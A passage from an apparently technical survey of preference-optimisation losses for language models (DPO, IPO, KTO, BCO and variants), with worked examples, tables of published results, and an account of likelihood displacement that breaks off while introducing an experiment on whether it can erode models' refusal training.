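Among four options, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, while D beats all three. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO favoured D and DPO favoured A. They attribute DPO's choice to A's 99 per cent win rate over B. That win rate has log-odds of 4.6, while the log-odds of D's three wins add up to 3.3. They also report that a larger β kept the IPO policy near the uniform reference but did not keep the DPO policy there.

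These DPO results are puzzling. If every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, so DPO's exact optimum also favours D. That optimum approaches the uniform policy as β grows, because none of these preferences is unanimous. The reported results are probably due to the particular comparisons sampled or to incomplete training, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the one with three responses.

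Which response IPO favours also depends on how often μ generates each one. If μ generates B 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, A's average win rate rises to 79 per cent and D's to only 73 per cent, so IPO favours A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence for both IPO and DPO.

### A wider family of losses

Tang and colleagues observed that these losses all come from classification, where a model learns to sort examples into two classes. Any function f that slopes downwards at zero can serve as a preference loss f(βm). They added three more from the classification literature:

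- exponential: e^(−βm)
- truncated quadratic: max(0, 1 − βm)²
- Savage: 1/(1 + e^(βm))²

A loss's behaviour at large margins determines how training treats a pair that the policy already orders correctly. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep increasing the margin, but with less weight as it grows. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop increasing it at 1/β, and the squared loss reduces it when it exceeds 1/β. When Tang and colleagues repeated the three-response experiment at β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses each put all the probability on A, while the other three kept the policy closer to uniform.

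Tang and colleagues describe their family of losses as convex, meaning that the curves never bend downwards, but the Savage loss does bend downwards at negative margins. It levels off on both sides, staying between 0 and 1, so a pair that the model ranks badly wrong has little influence. At −50 nats and β = 0.1, the pair's weight is 5 per cent of its starting value. Although the Savage loss is bounded, it has no finite target, whereas IPO's unbounded loss does have one. KTO's utility, covered in the next section, also flattens out on both sides.

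Close to the reference model, the differences mostly disappear. For small margins, a smooth loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0) · βm + ½ f″(0) · β²m²

The middle term favours the chosen response, and the last one penalises any change in the margin. Together they form a squared loss like IPO's, with a target margin that depends on f. For DPO this target is 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1, compared with 5 nats for IPO. By this measure, DPO needs a β four times as large as IPO's to limit the margin to the same degree. The approximation fails as the margin grows, and it doesn't apply to the hinge loss, which has a corner.

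### Label smoothing gives DPO a finite target

DPO can also acquire a stopping point without a new curve. Label smoothing treats each verdict as wrong with a small probability ε. The loss becomes a weighted average of the DPO loss for the recorded order and the DPO loss for the reverse order:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(βm) − ε · log σ(−βm)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, attribute this method, known as conservative DPO, to Mitchell. The gradient weight they derive simplifies to β · (σ(−βm) − ε), so smoothing subtracts a constant from DPO's sigmoid weight. The result is zero at

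m = log((1 − ε)/ε) / β

and negative beyond that. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target is 22 nats. It is 46 nats for ε = 0.01, and matching IPO's 5 nats would take an ε of 0.38. Smoothing therefore gives DPO a finite target, but at typical settings a distant one.

The next table compares where the losses settle in the two-response case when the records disagree, again at β = 0.1.

| Share of comparisons won | DPO | Smoothed DPO, ε = 0.1 | SLiC | IPO |
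|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 10 | 3 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 18.2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 100% | no limit | 22.0 | 10 or more | 5 |

SLiC has the same target margin whether a response wins narrowly or nearly always, so its margins reflect only which response wins more often. The other losses retain some information about how strong the preference is. IPO's margin is proportional to how far the preferred response's win rate exceeds one half, because conflicting labels for the same pair partly cancel.

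Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing biases the loss, so that the fitted preferences are weaker than the true ones. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the reverse order instead of adding it:

L = [−(1 − ε) · log σ(βm) + ε · log σ(−βm)] / (1 − 2ε)

If a known fraction ε of preference labels is wrong, the robust DPO loss from "Provably Robust DPO" equals, on average, the DPO loss on correct labels. In the paper's experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, robust DPO handled mislabelled pairs better than either DPO or conservative DPO.

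For a single pair, however, the unbiased loss of Chowdhury and colleagues has no finite stopping point. The sigmoid weight becomes σ(−βm) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never falls below 0.125 for ε = 0.1, so the loss on that pair falls without limit as the margin grows. The loss is unbiased only as an average over many verdicts, and a pair judged once has only one. Conservative DPO has a finite target because it keeps the bias that Chowdhury and colleagues remove.

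### What early stopping changes

An infinite target matters only if training gets near it. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can limit DPO's overfitting, and *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that practitioners usually run DPO for only a few passes through the data.

DPO puts no limit on the relative margin, but the margin grows more and more slowly. Suppose a policy trains on one pair, with a free parameter for each response, by plain gradient descent with small steps. At β = 0.1, compared with reaching a relative margin of 10 nats, reaching 20 takes three times as many steps and reaching 50 takes 56 times as many.

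β also has some effect on the margin when a run has a fixed length. The number of steps that raises the margin to 10 nats at β = 0.1 raises it to only 5.6 nats at β = 1 and 1.0 at β = 10. The claim that β doesn't matter in DPO therefore applies only in the limit of long training.

Early stopping is still a weaker safeguard than a finite target, because its effect depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. IPO's target at β = 0.1 is also half the 10 nats in this example. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which partly undoes the slowing caused by shrinking gradients. This helps explain how the three-response experiment reached a one-sided policy in 18,000 steps.

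### IPO on language models

Azar and colleagues left experiments on language models to future work. Tang and colleagues have since made the most detailed comparison of loss shapes, using each of the six losses to train small T5 models to summarise text. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the training pairs and compared the trained models' summaries with those of a fixed, stronger policy. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with an evaluation every 2,000.

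The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at a β of about 1 on Tang and colleagues' scale, and most of the others did best at about 10. At large values of β, the same two losses also produced the smallest divergences from the reference model. The hinge loss produced larger ones, and the losses under which training on a pair never stops produced the largest. At small values of β, the shape of the loss made little difference to the divergence.

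However, the six losses produced similar curves when Tang and colleagues plotted quality against divergence. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, peaking at a similar height and divergence for each loss. In a separate test, a PaLM 2 model compared 2,000 summaries with the reference model's, and the choice of β again mattered more than the choice of loss. A finite target changed how far the policy diverged at a given β but did not improve the trade-off between divergence and quality.

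IPO had no consistent advantage in other comparisons. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match the scores of a separate reward model. This did about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than both when the data were biased. *POPri* (2025), a paper on generating synthetic text from private data, tested IPO because DPO was overfitting. IPO did not fix the overfitting and gave worse results, so the final method uses DPO.

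*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods at several model sizes. In one comparison below 7 billion parameters, IPO reached 52.2 per cent accuracy, KTO 51.2 and DPO 49.1, and all three trailed plain supervised fine-tuning at 54.4. At 7 billion parameters, DPO reached 83.9 per cent, IPO 81.4 and KTO 80.2, all ahead of supervised fine-tuning at 76.4. DPO's results at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2 points between random seeds, so gaps of 2 or 3 points between the losses are weak evidence for any ranking. These scores don't measure how far each model moved from its reference model. A later section covers how IPO's quality changes as divergence grows.

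Tang and colleagues' measurements suggest why a target margin does so little to control divergence. While training with the squared loss, they tracked half the squared relative margin, averaged over pairs in the dataset. In the range where this average was most closely related to the divergence, it rose from roughly 0.03 to 3 as the divergence rose from roughly 0.3 to 30 nats. A value of 3 corresponds to a typical relative margin of about 2.5 nats, so the policy could be about 30 nats from the reference model while the margins on the dataset's pairs had changed by only a few nats. When β was small and the margins grew quickly, the average and the divergence were even less closely related.

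Tang and colleagues prove that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the average gradient of half the squared relative margin when both responses come from the current policy. IPO's squared term has the right form for a KL penalty, but IPO computes it on old responses, so this result does not apply.

Calandriello and colleagues proposed an online version of IPO that samples both responses from the policy as it trains and uses a preference model to pick the better one. They prove that its average update follows the gradient of an objective equal to the probability that the policy's response is preferred to one from a fixed copy of the current policy, minus β times the actual KL divergence. The online version thus restores the KL penalty that the offline loss only approximates, but it requires generating and judging new responses throughout training, which DPO and IPO were designed to avoid.

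## Scoring single responses against a reference point with a saturating utility

DPO, SLiC and IPO learn from pairs of responses. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) instead learns from labels on single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which are cheaper and more plentiful. Since there is no second response to compare against, KTO compares the response's log-ratio with a reference point and passes the difference through a sigmoid, which keeps the utility within a fixed range.

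### The value function of prospect theory

A gamble that wins $100 with a probability of 80 per cent and loses $100 otherwise is worth $60 on average. Most people would give it up for much less, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, point out. Prospect theory accounts for this by replacing each outcome z with a subjective value:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at least z₀

v(z) = −λ · (z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

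The reference point z₀ might be a person's current wealth. An α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, so a second $100 adds less value than the first. A λ above 1 produces loss aversion, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what sure sum they would accept in place of various gambles, and the median estimates were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. With these parameters and a reference point of zero, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. The gamble's average value is 20.1, the same as that of a sure $30.

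The full theory also has a weighting function, because people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues left it out of KTO, arguing that people never see the full distribution of a model's responses. Liu and colleagues put it back, assuming that people distort the probabilities of text as they do those of money.

### Human-aware losses

To apply the theory to language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues treat a response's log-ratio as the outcome, measured in nats instead of dollars. They define a human-aware loss as one that has the form

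average of a · v(r − r₀) + a constant

Here r is the log-ratio times a positive factor, and r₀ is the average of r over some distribution of comparison responses. The function v must be non-decreasing, and a is a non-zero coefficient. Only the comparison distribution may depend on the policy or the reference model.

DPO fits this form if the comparison distribution always returns the rejected response, so each pair's reference point r₀ is the implicit reward of its rejected response. If the implicit reward includes a factor of β, r − r₀ is β times the relative margin, and setting v = log σ and a = −1 gives the DPO loss. IPO's squared loss does not fit in the same way, because it rises again above the target margin, whereas v must never decrease.

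The definition requires neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion. DPO fits it, but DPO's log σ is concave everywhere, so its slope grows as a response falls further below the reference point, whereas diminishing sensitivity to losses would make the slope shrink. Fitting the definition is therefore weak evidence that a loss function resembles human judgement.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four methods on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. Two were human-aware losses, DPO and an offline version of PPO, and the other two were the original SLiC and a form of supervised fine-tuning that marks responses as good or bad. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. Because the four methods differ in many other ways, we can't conclude from this comparison that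 meeting the definition of a human-aware loss is what matters. A more useful result was that offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest, even though it used only rewards of +1 and −1. This suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough.

### The KTO loss

Write ℓ for a response's log-ratio. The loss for one example is

λ_D · [1 − σ(β(ℓ − z₀))] if the response is desirable

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ℓ))] if it is undesirable

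The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. With β = 0.1, a reference point of 2 nats and a log-ratio of 5 nats, the loss is 0.43 for a desirable response and 0.57 for an undesirable one.

KTO replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function with a sigmoid because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The power function's slope is infinite at the reference point, which is where every example starts. The sigmoid also bends downwards above the reference point and upwards below it, but it flattens far more. With α = 0.88, the power function's slope 50 nats above the reference point is still 63 per cent of its slope at 1 nat, compared with under 3 per cent for the sigmoid at β = 0.1. KTO's saturation therefore comes from the sigmoid and not from Tversky and Kahneman's data, since their function has no ceiling.

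KTO also changes loss aversion by basing its weights on each example's label, whereas in prospect theory λ depends on which side of the reference point an outcome falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the total weight on desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_D would be 10 to 15. The recommended range slightly favours gains, whereas the median person gives more weight to losses, but they suggest favouring losses for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

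"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" describes β as a measure of risk aversion, because a larger β makes the utility flatten sooner. β multiplies the gap between the log-ratio and the reference point, and the loss has no separate divergence penalty.

### Estimating the reference point

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence for the given prompt, based on the idea that people judge a response against all the others they could have received. Computing it would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow.

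In practice, KTO estimates the reference point z₀ from each microbatch, the small group of examples that the hardware processes together. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt in the group and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, KTO sets z₀ to zero. All examples in the microbatch share the same z₀.

Suppose four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 1.2, −0.4, 2.0 and 0.8. Their average is 0.9, so the reference point z₀ is 0.9, and a desirable response with a log-ratio of 3 is 2.1 nats above it. If the log-ratios were −2.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.8, their average would be −0.5 and z₀ would be clamped to 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched pairs because people often selected the matched responses for being notably good or bad, which gives them unusually large log-ratios.

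The reference point is meant to stop the policy from lowering the loss by making responses more probable regardless of the prompt. For example, a policy might learn to favour bulleted lists whatever the question. If the dataset's responses contain many lists, their log-ratios rise for both matched and mismatched prompts. If every log-ratio rises by 2, the desirable response's log-ratio goes from 3 to 5 and z₀ from 0.9 to 2.9. The gap is still 2.1 nats, so the loss does not change. To reduce the loss, the policy must raise the response's probability more for its own prompt than for others.

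Although z₀ estimates a KL divergence, it does not work as a penalty on divergence, because KTO treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Each update still raises the probability of a desirable response through whichever change to the network does so fastest, even a blunt one. The reference point z₀ affects only the size of the update, and it can do so unhelpfully. For example, for a desirable response with a log-ratio of 30 nats at β = 0.1, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.045 when z₀ is 0 and 0.197 when z₀ is 20. If the policy drifts and z₀ rises this much, KTO pushes four times as hard on a response that it had almost stopped pushing on. For undesirable responses already below the reference point, a rise in z₀ weakens the push.

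The estimate is also biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. A true KL divergence is never negative, but an average over text that the policy did not generate can be, and replacing negative averages with zero biases the estimate upwards. The policy may also bias it downwards by learning to give undesirable responses less probability after any prompt, which lowers the average. After supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest fixing z₀ at zero in that case to save computation.

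Answers paired with the wrong questions also provide little information about the answers the policy now gives. The estimated z₀ could stay near zero even if the policy were 45 nats from its reference model on its own samples, as it was in one of Song and colleagues' DPO runs.

### Which examples keep their influence

KTO's gradient weight for one example is βλ · σ(u) · σ(−u), where u = β(ℓ − z₀) and λ is the weight for the example's label. The table compares σ(u) · σ(−u) with DPO's σ(−u), where u is instead β times the relative margin. The KTO column applies to both desirable and undesirable responses because σ(u) · σ(−u) is symmetric around u = 0.

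| Scaled value u | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO both give little weight to examples that the policy already handles well. On examples that it gets badly wrong, DPO's weight is close to its maximum, while KTO's is close to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, since a desirable response with a very low implicit reward may be mislabeled. But it may also be a correct example that is hard to learn, and KTO gives little weight to either. They warn that this can cause underfitting and suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data. *FocalPO* (2025) applies the same idea to pairs, using a loss that gives less weight to those the model has trouble ranking.

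The filter is weak at typical settings. With β = 0.1, a scaled value of −5 means a log-ratio 50 nats below the reference point. At 10 nats below, KTO's weight is still 79 per cent of its maximum. Every example starts with its log-ratio and reference point both at zero, where the weight is highest. A mislabelled response therefore has full influence at first, and loses it only if training on other examples pushes its log-ratio far in the direction opposite to the one its label favours.

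### Contradictory labels

Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer response A and 40 per cent prefer response B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO's best policy can still give B the higher probability if the reference model's probability for B is high enough relative to A's. KTO's update raises A's probability relative to B's whenever λ_D and λ_U are equal. They argue that KTO therefore has better worst-case results on noisy data.

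In this example, the reference model gives A a probability of 20 per cent and B 80 per cent. DPO's best policy multiplies the odds of A against B, which start at 1 to 4, by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). KTO has no comparable end point, so the last column shows how strongly it pushes towards A once A has reached 99 per cent, as a share of its initial push. This calculation uses the exact KL divergence as the reference point.

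| β | A's probability under DPO's best policy | KTO's remaining push at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 92% |

At β = 1, DPO raises A from 20 to 27 per cent and leaves B ahead. This is hard to call a fault, because the resulting policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty for a 60 per cent preference, and a narrow majority does not outweigh a four-to-one starting advantage when the penalty is strong. A developer who wants A to win can lower β. At β = 0.1, B stays ahead only if the reference model favours it by more than 4 nats, or about 58 to 1. However, a difference of 4 nats is small between long responses.

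KTO's push towards A weakens but never reaches zero or reverses. Its gradient is proportional to 2p − 1 for a majority of p, so a larger majority moves the model faster, but with enough training a 51 per cent majority would drive A towards certainty just as a unanimous one would. The current text of the paper claims only that the update moves in A's direction, which would be true even if the model moved much too far. If the aim is to stay near the reference model unless the evidence is strong, DPO's anchor works as intended, and KTO has no equivalent. DPO loses this advantage when the labels are unanimous, because it then has no finite target either.

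Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude from another theorem that fitting preferences does not determine the utility people get from responses, but their proof holds the reference point z₀ fixed. For example, rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 6 and 5, with the better response chosen 73 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and z₀ = 0, the sigmoid turns the first pair into values of 0.73 and 0.5 and the second into 0.998 and 0.993. If z₀ were instead the policy's average reward, as in the theory behind KTO, it would rise by 5 along with the rewards and the values would not change.

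### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same seven models with KTO, splitting each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the target answers for supervised fine-tuning. KTO performed about as well as DPO at every size when supervised fine-tuning came first. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Models trained with DPO alone gave much longer answers, some of which included whole invented conversations, while KTO left answer length roughly unchanged.

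KTO might have benefited from data that originally came in pairs. To check, the researchers discarded up to 90 per cent of the desirable examples for Llama 7B, so that most undesirable ones had no counterpart. They raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. The resulting model still beat the one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

They also used KTO to train Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, keeping only one response per prompt. This removed 72 per cent of the data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against the target answers was 63.1 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for KTO and 60.0 per cent for DPO on all the data. The margins of error were nearly 4 points, so the three models' results are not clearly different. Human judges found a larger, significant difference between the two models trained on all the data. In 214 comparisons for each model, they preferred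 KTO's answers to the targets 72.9 per cent of the time and DPO's 62.1 per cent of the time.

All these results measure answer quality, so they do not show whether KTO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did in reaching that quality.

### What each part of the loss contributes

The most informative experiment removed parts of KTO one at a time. Each run started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, and made one pass through the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The tests included GSM8K for mathematics problems, BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) for difficult reasoning, TydiQA for question answering in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2 for win rate on general instructions.

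| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 31.2 |
| KTO, z₀ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 29.0 |
| KTO, concave value (log σ) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.6 |
| KTO, linear value | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 33.6 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 | 36.8 |

The concave version replaces KTO's sigmoid with the curve that DPO uses, so examples far on the wrong side of the reference point keep nearly full weight. Although it learns from single responses, it scores within 3 points of DPO on all four tests. KTO's advantage in this experiment therefore appears to come from the shape of the curve, not the form of the labels. The sigmoid did not help on every test, since replacing it recovers the 5 points that KTO loses on TydiQA.

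With a linear value function, the weight never falls, so training keeps lowering the probability of undesirable responses however improbable they already are. The unlikelihood training that Rafailov and colleagues tested behaves similarly. The other three scores stay near or above those of the untrained model, but the BBH score collapses to 6.1, so some flattening of the value function is evidently important.

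Fixing the reference point at zero lowers scores by about 4 points on GSM8K and BBH and has almost no effect on AlpacaEval 2. Removing the reference model lowers scores by 6 points on GSM8K and 1 on BBH. However, this version needed its own setting of λ_D, and slightly higher or lower values reduced both scores by several points.

Other settings mattered just as much. Halving λ_D in standard KTO lowered BBH from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it lowered GSM8K from 53.5 to 43.0. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered GSM8K to 45.0. The paper gives one score per version and no measure of variation between runs. The collapse with a linear value function is too large to dismiss, but the 4-point effect of the reference point could partly be due to tuning.

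### A classifier with a movable reference point

The concave version of KTO is almost an ordinary binary classifier of desirable and undesirable responses, with the implicit reward as its score. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, show how the standard loss for such a classifier, binary cross-entropy, relates to DPO. If the chosen response has an implicit reward of a and the rejected one b, then

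−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is the cross-entropy, which has a separate term for each response and so needs no pairs. Reducing the cross-entropy therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The inequality holds because the product (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b) exceeds 1 + e^(−(a − b)), the term inside the DPO loss, by e^(−a) + e^b.

This excess can be large, so Jung and colleagues subtract a reward shift δ from both implicit rewards. This leaves the DPO loss unchanged, and the excess is smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. With unpaired data, they set δ to the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, smoothed over recent batches.

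In effect, δ is a reference point, and unlike KTO's z₀ it can be negative. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 20 nats and the rejected one's by 40. The implicit rewards are −2 and −4, and the losses are:

| Loss | Value |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 |
| Cross-entropy, no shift | 2.15 |
| Cross-entropy, δ = −3 | 0.63 |

Without the shift, the loss is high because the chosen response is far less probable than under the reference model. With the shift, most of that loss disappears because the chosen response is still above the midpoint. The shift brings the classifier closer to DPO, including DPO's lack of a penalty when both probabilities fall. KTO's reference point never goes below zero, so a desirable response that loses probability always counts as a loss, though the loss carries less weight as the probability falls further.

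Jung and colleagues also address feedback in which the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels come from different kinds of prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will be on writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels on coding prompts. The model could then learn to separate the topics instead of good answers from bad ones. Their method, BCO, trains a small classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to come from the thumbs-up data relative to the thumbs-down data, and multiplies the loss on thumbs-down examples by that ratio. A thumbs-down on a typical writing prompt therefore counts for more than one on a typical coding prompt.

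They tested the two additions on the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The win rate was 12.2 per cent with plain cross-entropy, 13.8 with the shift, 14.8 with the reweighting and 16.2 with both.

### Three utilities compared on images

In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) tested the shape of the utility on diffusion models that generate images from text, starting from noise and removing it over many steps. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, applies KTO's loss to the log-ratio of a single step. They compared the sigmoid with the concave curve log σ(u) and the convex curve −log σ(−u). The convex curve reverses DPO's weighting, with a weight of 0.007 at a scaled value of −5 and 0.993 at 5, so training concentrates on examples the model already handles well.

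A small experiment with points on a plane shows how the utilities differ. The desirable points clustered around (0.3, 0.8) and the undesirable ones around (0.3, 0.6), while the original model generated points around (0.5, 0.8). With the concave utility, the trained model avoided the undesirable cluster so strongly that it also missed the desirable one. With the convex utility, training worked much like supervised fine-tuning, and the model reached the desirable cluster but still produced some undesirable points. The sigmoid gave the best balance between reaching the desirable cluster and avoiding the undesirable one. It also scored highest when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each utility.

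In the two-dimensional experiment, the model trained with the concave utility overshot its goal because the weight on undesirable points stays high until the model has moved well away from them. This is some evidence that the shape of the utility can affect where a model ends up, but the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a language model.

Human judges preferred the sigmoid version's images 69 per cent of the time over those from a published model trained with a diffusion form of DPO. That comparison does not isolate the utility's effect, because the Diffusion-KTO model also trained on a different mix of examples, 80 per cent of them desirable. Li and colleagues consider the best choice of utility an open question.

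### Later comparisons with DPO

Other groups have often found that KTO performs worse than DPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved the win rate by only about half as much as DPO. They also simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback with three datasets, and KTO failed to improve StableLM 2 on two of them. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for answer length. KTO scored below DPO in all four settings, though narrowly in three. *FocalPO*, which also gives less weight to badly ranked examples, beat DPO in all four, which suggests that this weighting does not by itself explain KTO's weaker results.

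The learning rate may explain part of the gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's, and they recommend 0.000005 for models of about 8 billion parameters. Jung and colleagues used 0.000001 for every method, and Yuan and colleagues tried no higher rate. But the learning rate is not a full explanation, because KTO did well in the KTO paper's main experiments, which also used DPO's lower rate.

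Label quality is another plausible explanation for the mixed results. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory, but they did not test this by varying only the noise.

Recent work on agents and code is less favourable to DPO. *Bathys* (2026), a paper on training search agents, reports that KTO produced a stronger and more stable model than DPO from the same pool of recorded searches. KTO could use every labelled search, while DPO needed successes paired with failures, so the two models may have differed because of the data used as well as the loss. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), both methods learned from the same pool of programs that had passed or failed their tests, and their scores differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on each of seven measures.

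## Why both responses can lose probability, and how losses are changed to prevent it

DPO, SLiC and IPO depend only on the relative margin, so they all allow likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable while the loss decreases. Most fixes add or change a term so that the loss also depends on the chosen response's own probability.

### One loss, many policies

Multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor adds the same amount to both log-ratios, so the margin between them does not change. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, conclude that the DPO loss does not determine a unique best policy. They make the same point about IPO, which controls the ratio between the two probabilities but not either one separately.

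The earlier example from Azar and colleagues, with three equally likely responses and data on only the first two, shows how much the policies that minimise the IPO loss can differ. If the first response always beats the second, any policy that makes the first e^(0.5/β) times as probable as the second minimises the loss. At β = 0.1, this ratio is 148, so the three responses could have probabilities of 66.2, 0.4 and 33.3 per cent, or of 1, 0.007 and 99 per cent. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a single best policy assumes that the data cover every response the reference model can produce, which no real dataset does.

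The next example starts from a reference model that assigns probability 0.4 to the chosen response, 0.4 to the rejected response and 0.2 to an unseen response. The losses use β = 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | Relative margin | DPO loss | IPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
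| Policy B | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.21 |

Policy A produces the chosen response about 80% of the time. Policy B produces the unseen response 90% of the time and has more than twice the divergence, but neither loss distinguishes the two policies. Both policies are also close to IPO's target of 5 nats, so a finite target does not help here.

Real pairs leave far more room for this. In the earlier example with log-probabilities of −40 and −38, the two responses together have about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the reference model's probability, and the rest belongs to responses outside the pair.

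### Evidence from training runs

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They apply it to a whole dataset only when the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower after training than before.

Many groups have seen both responses lose probability during DPO training. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both log-probabilities fell, and the rejected response's fell faster. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data, with probability concentrating on outputs the model was already confident in. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, found that the sum of the two log-ratios fell steeply during DPO training.

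Not every reported case meets the definition. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports that under DPO the chosen response's implicit reward rose at first and then fell to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. Even after this decline, the chosen response was therefore still more probable than under the reference model.

### Where the lost probability goes

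Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse. To see which occurs, they used prompts that state an opinion and ask the model to agree or disagree in a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

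| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
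| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

When the preferred and dispreferred tokens were opposites, the probability moved to harmless variants, such as the same word with a leading space. When they were near-synonyms, some of it moved to words with the opposite meaning. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the preceding supervised stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, and also in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning. IPO gave similar results.

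In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tested whether this could undo safety training. They had two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers got the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

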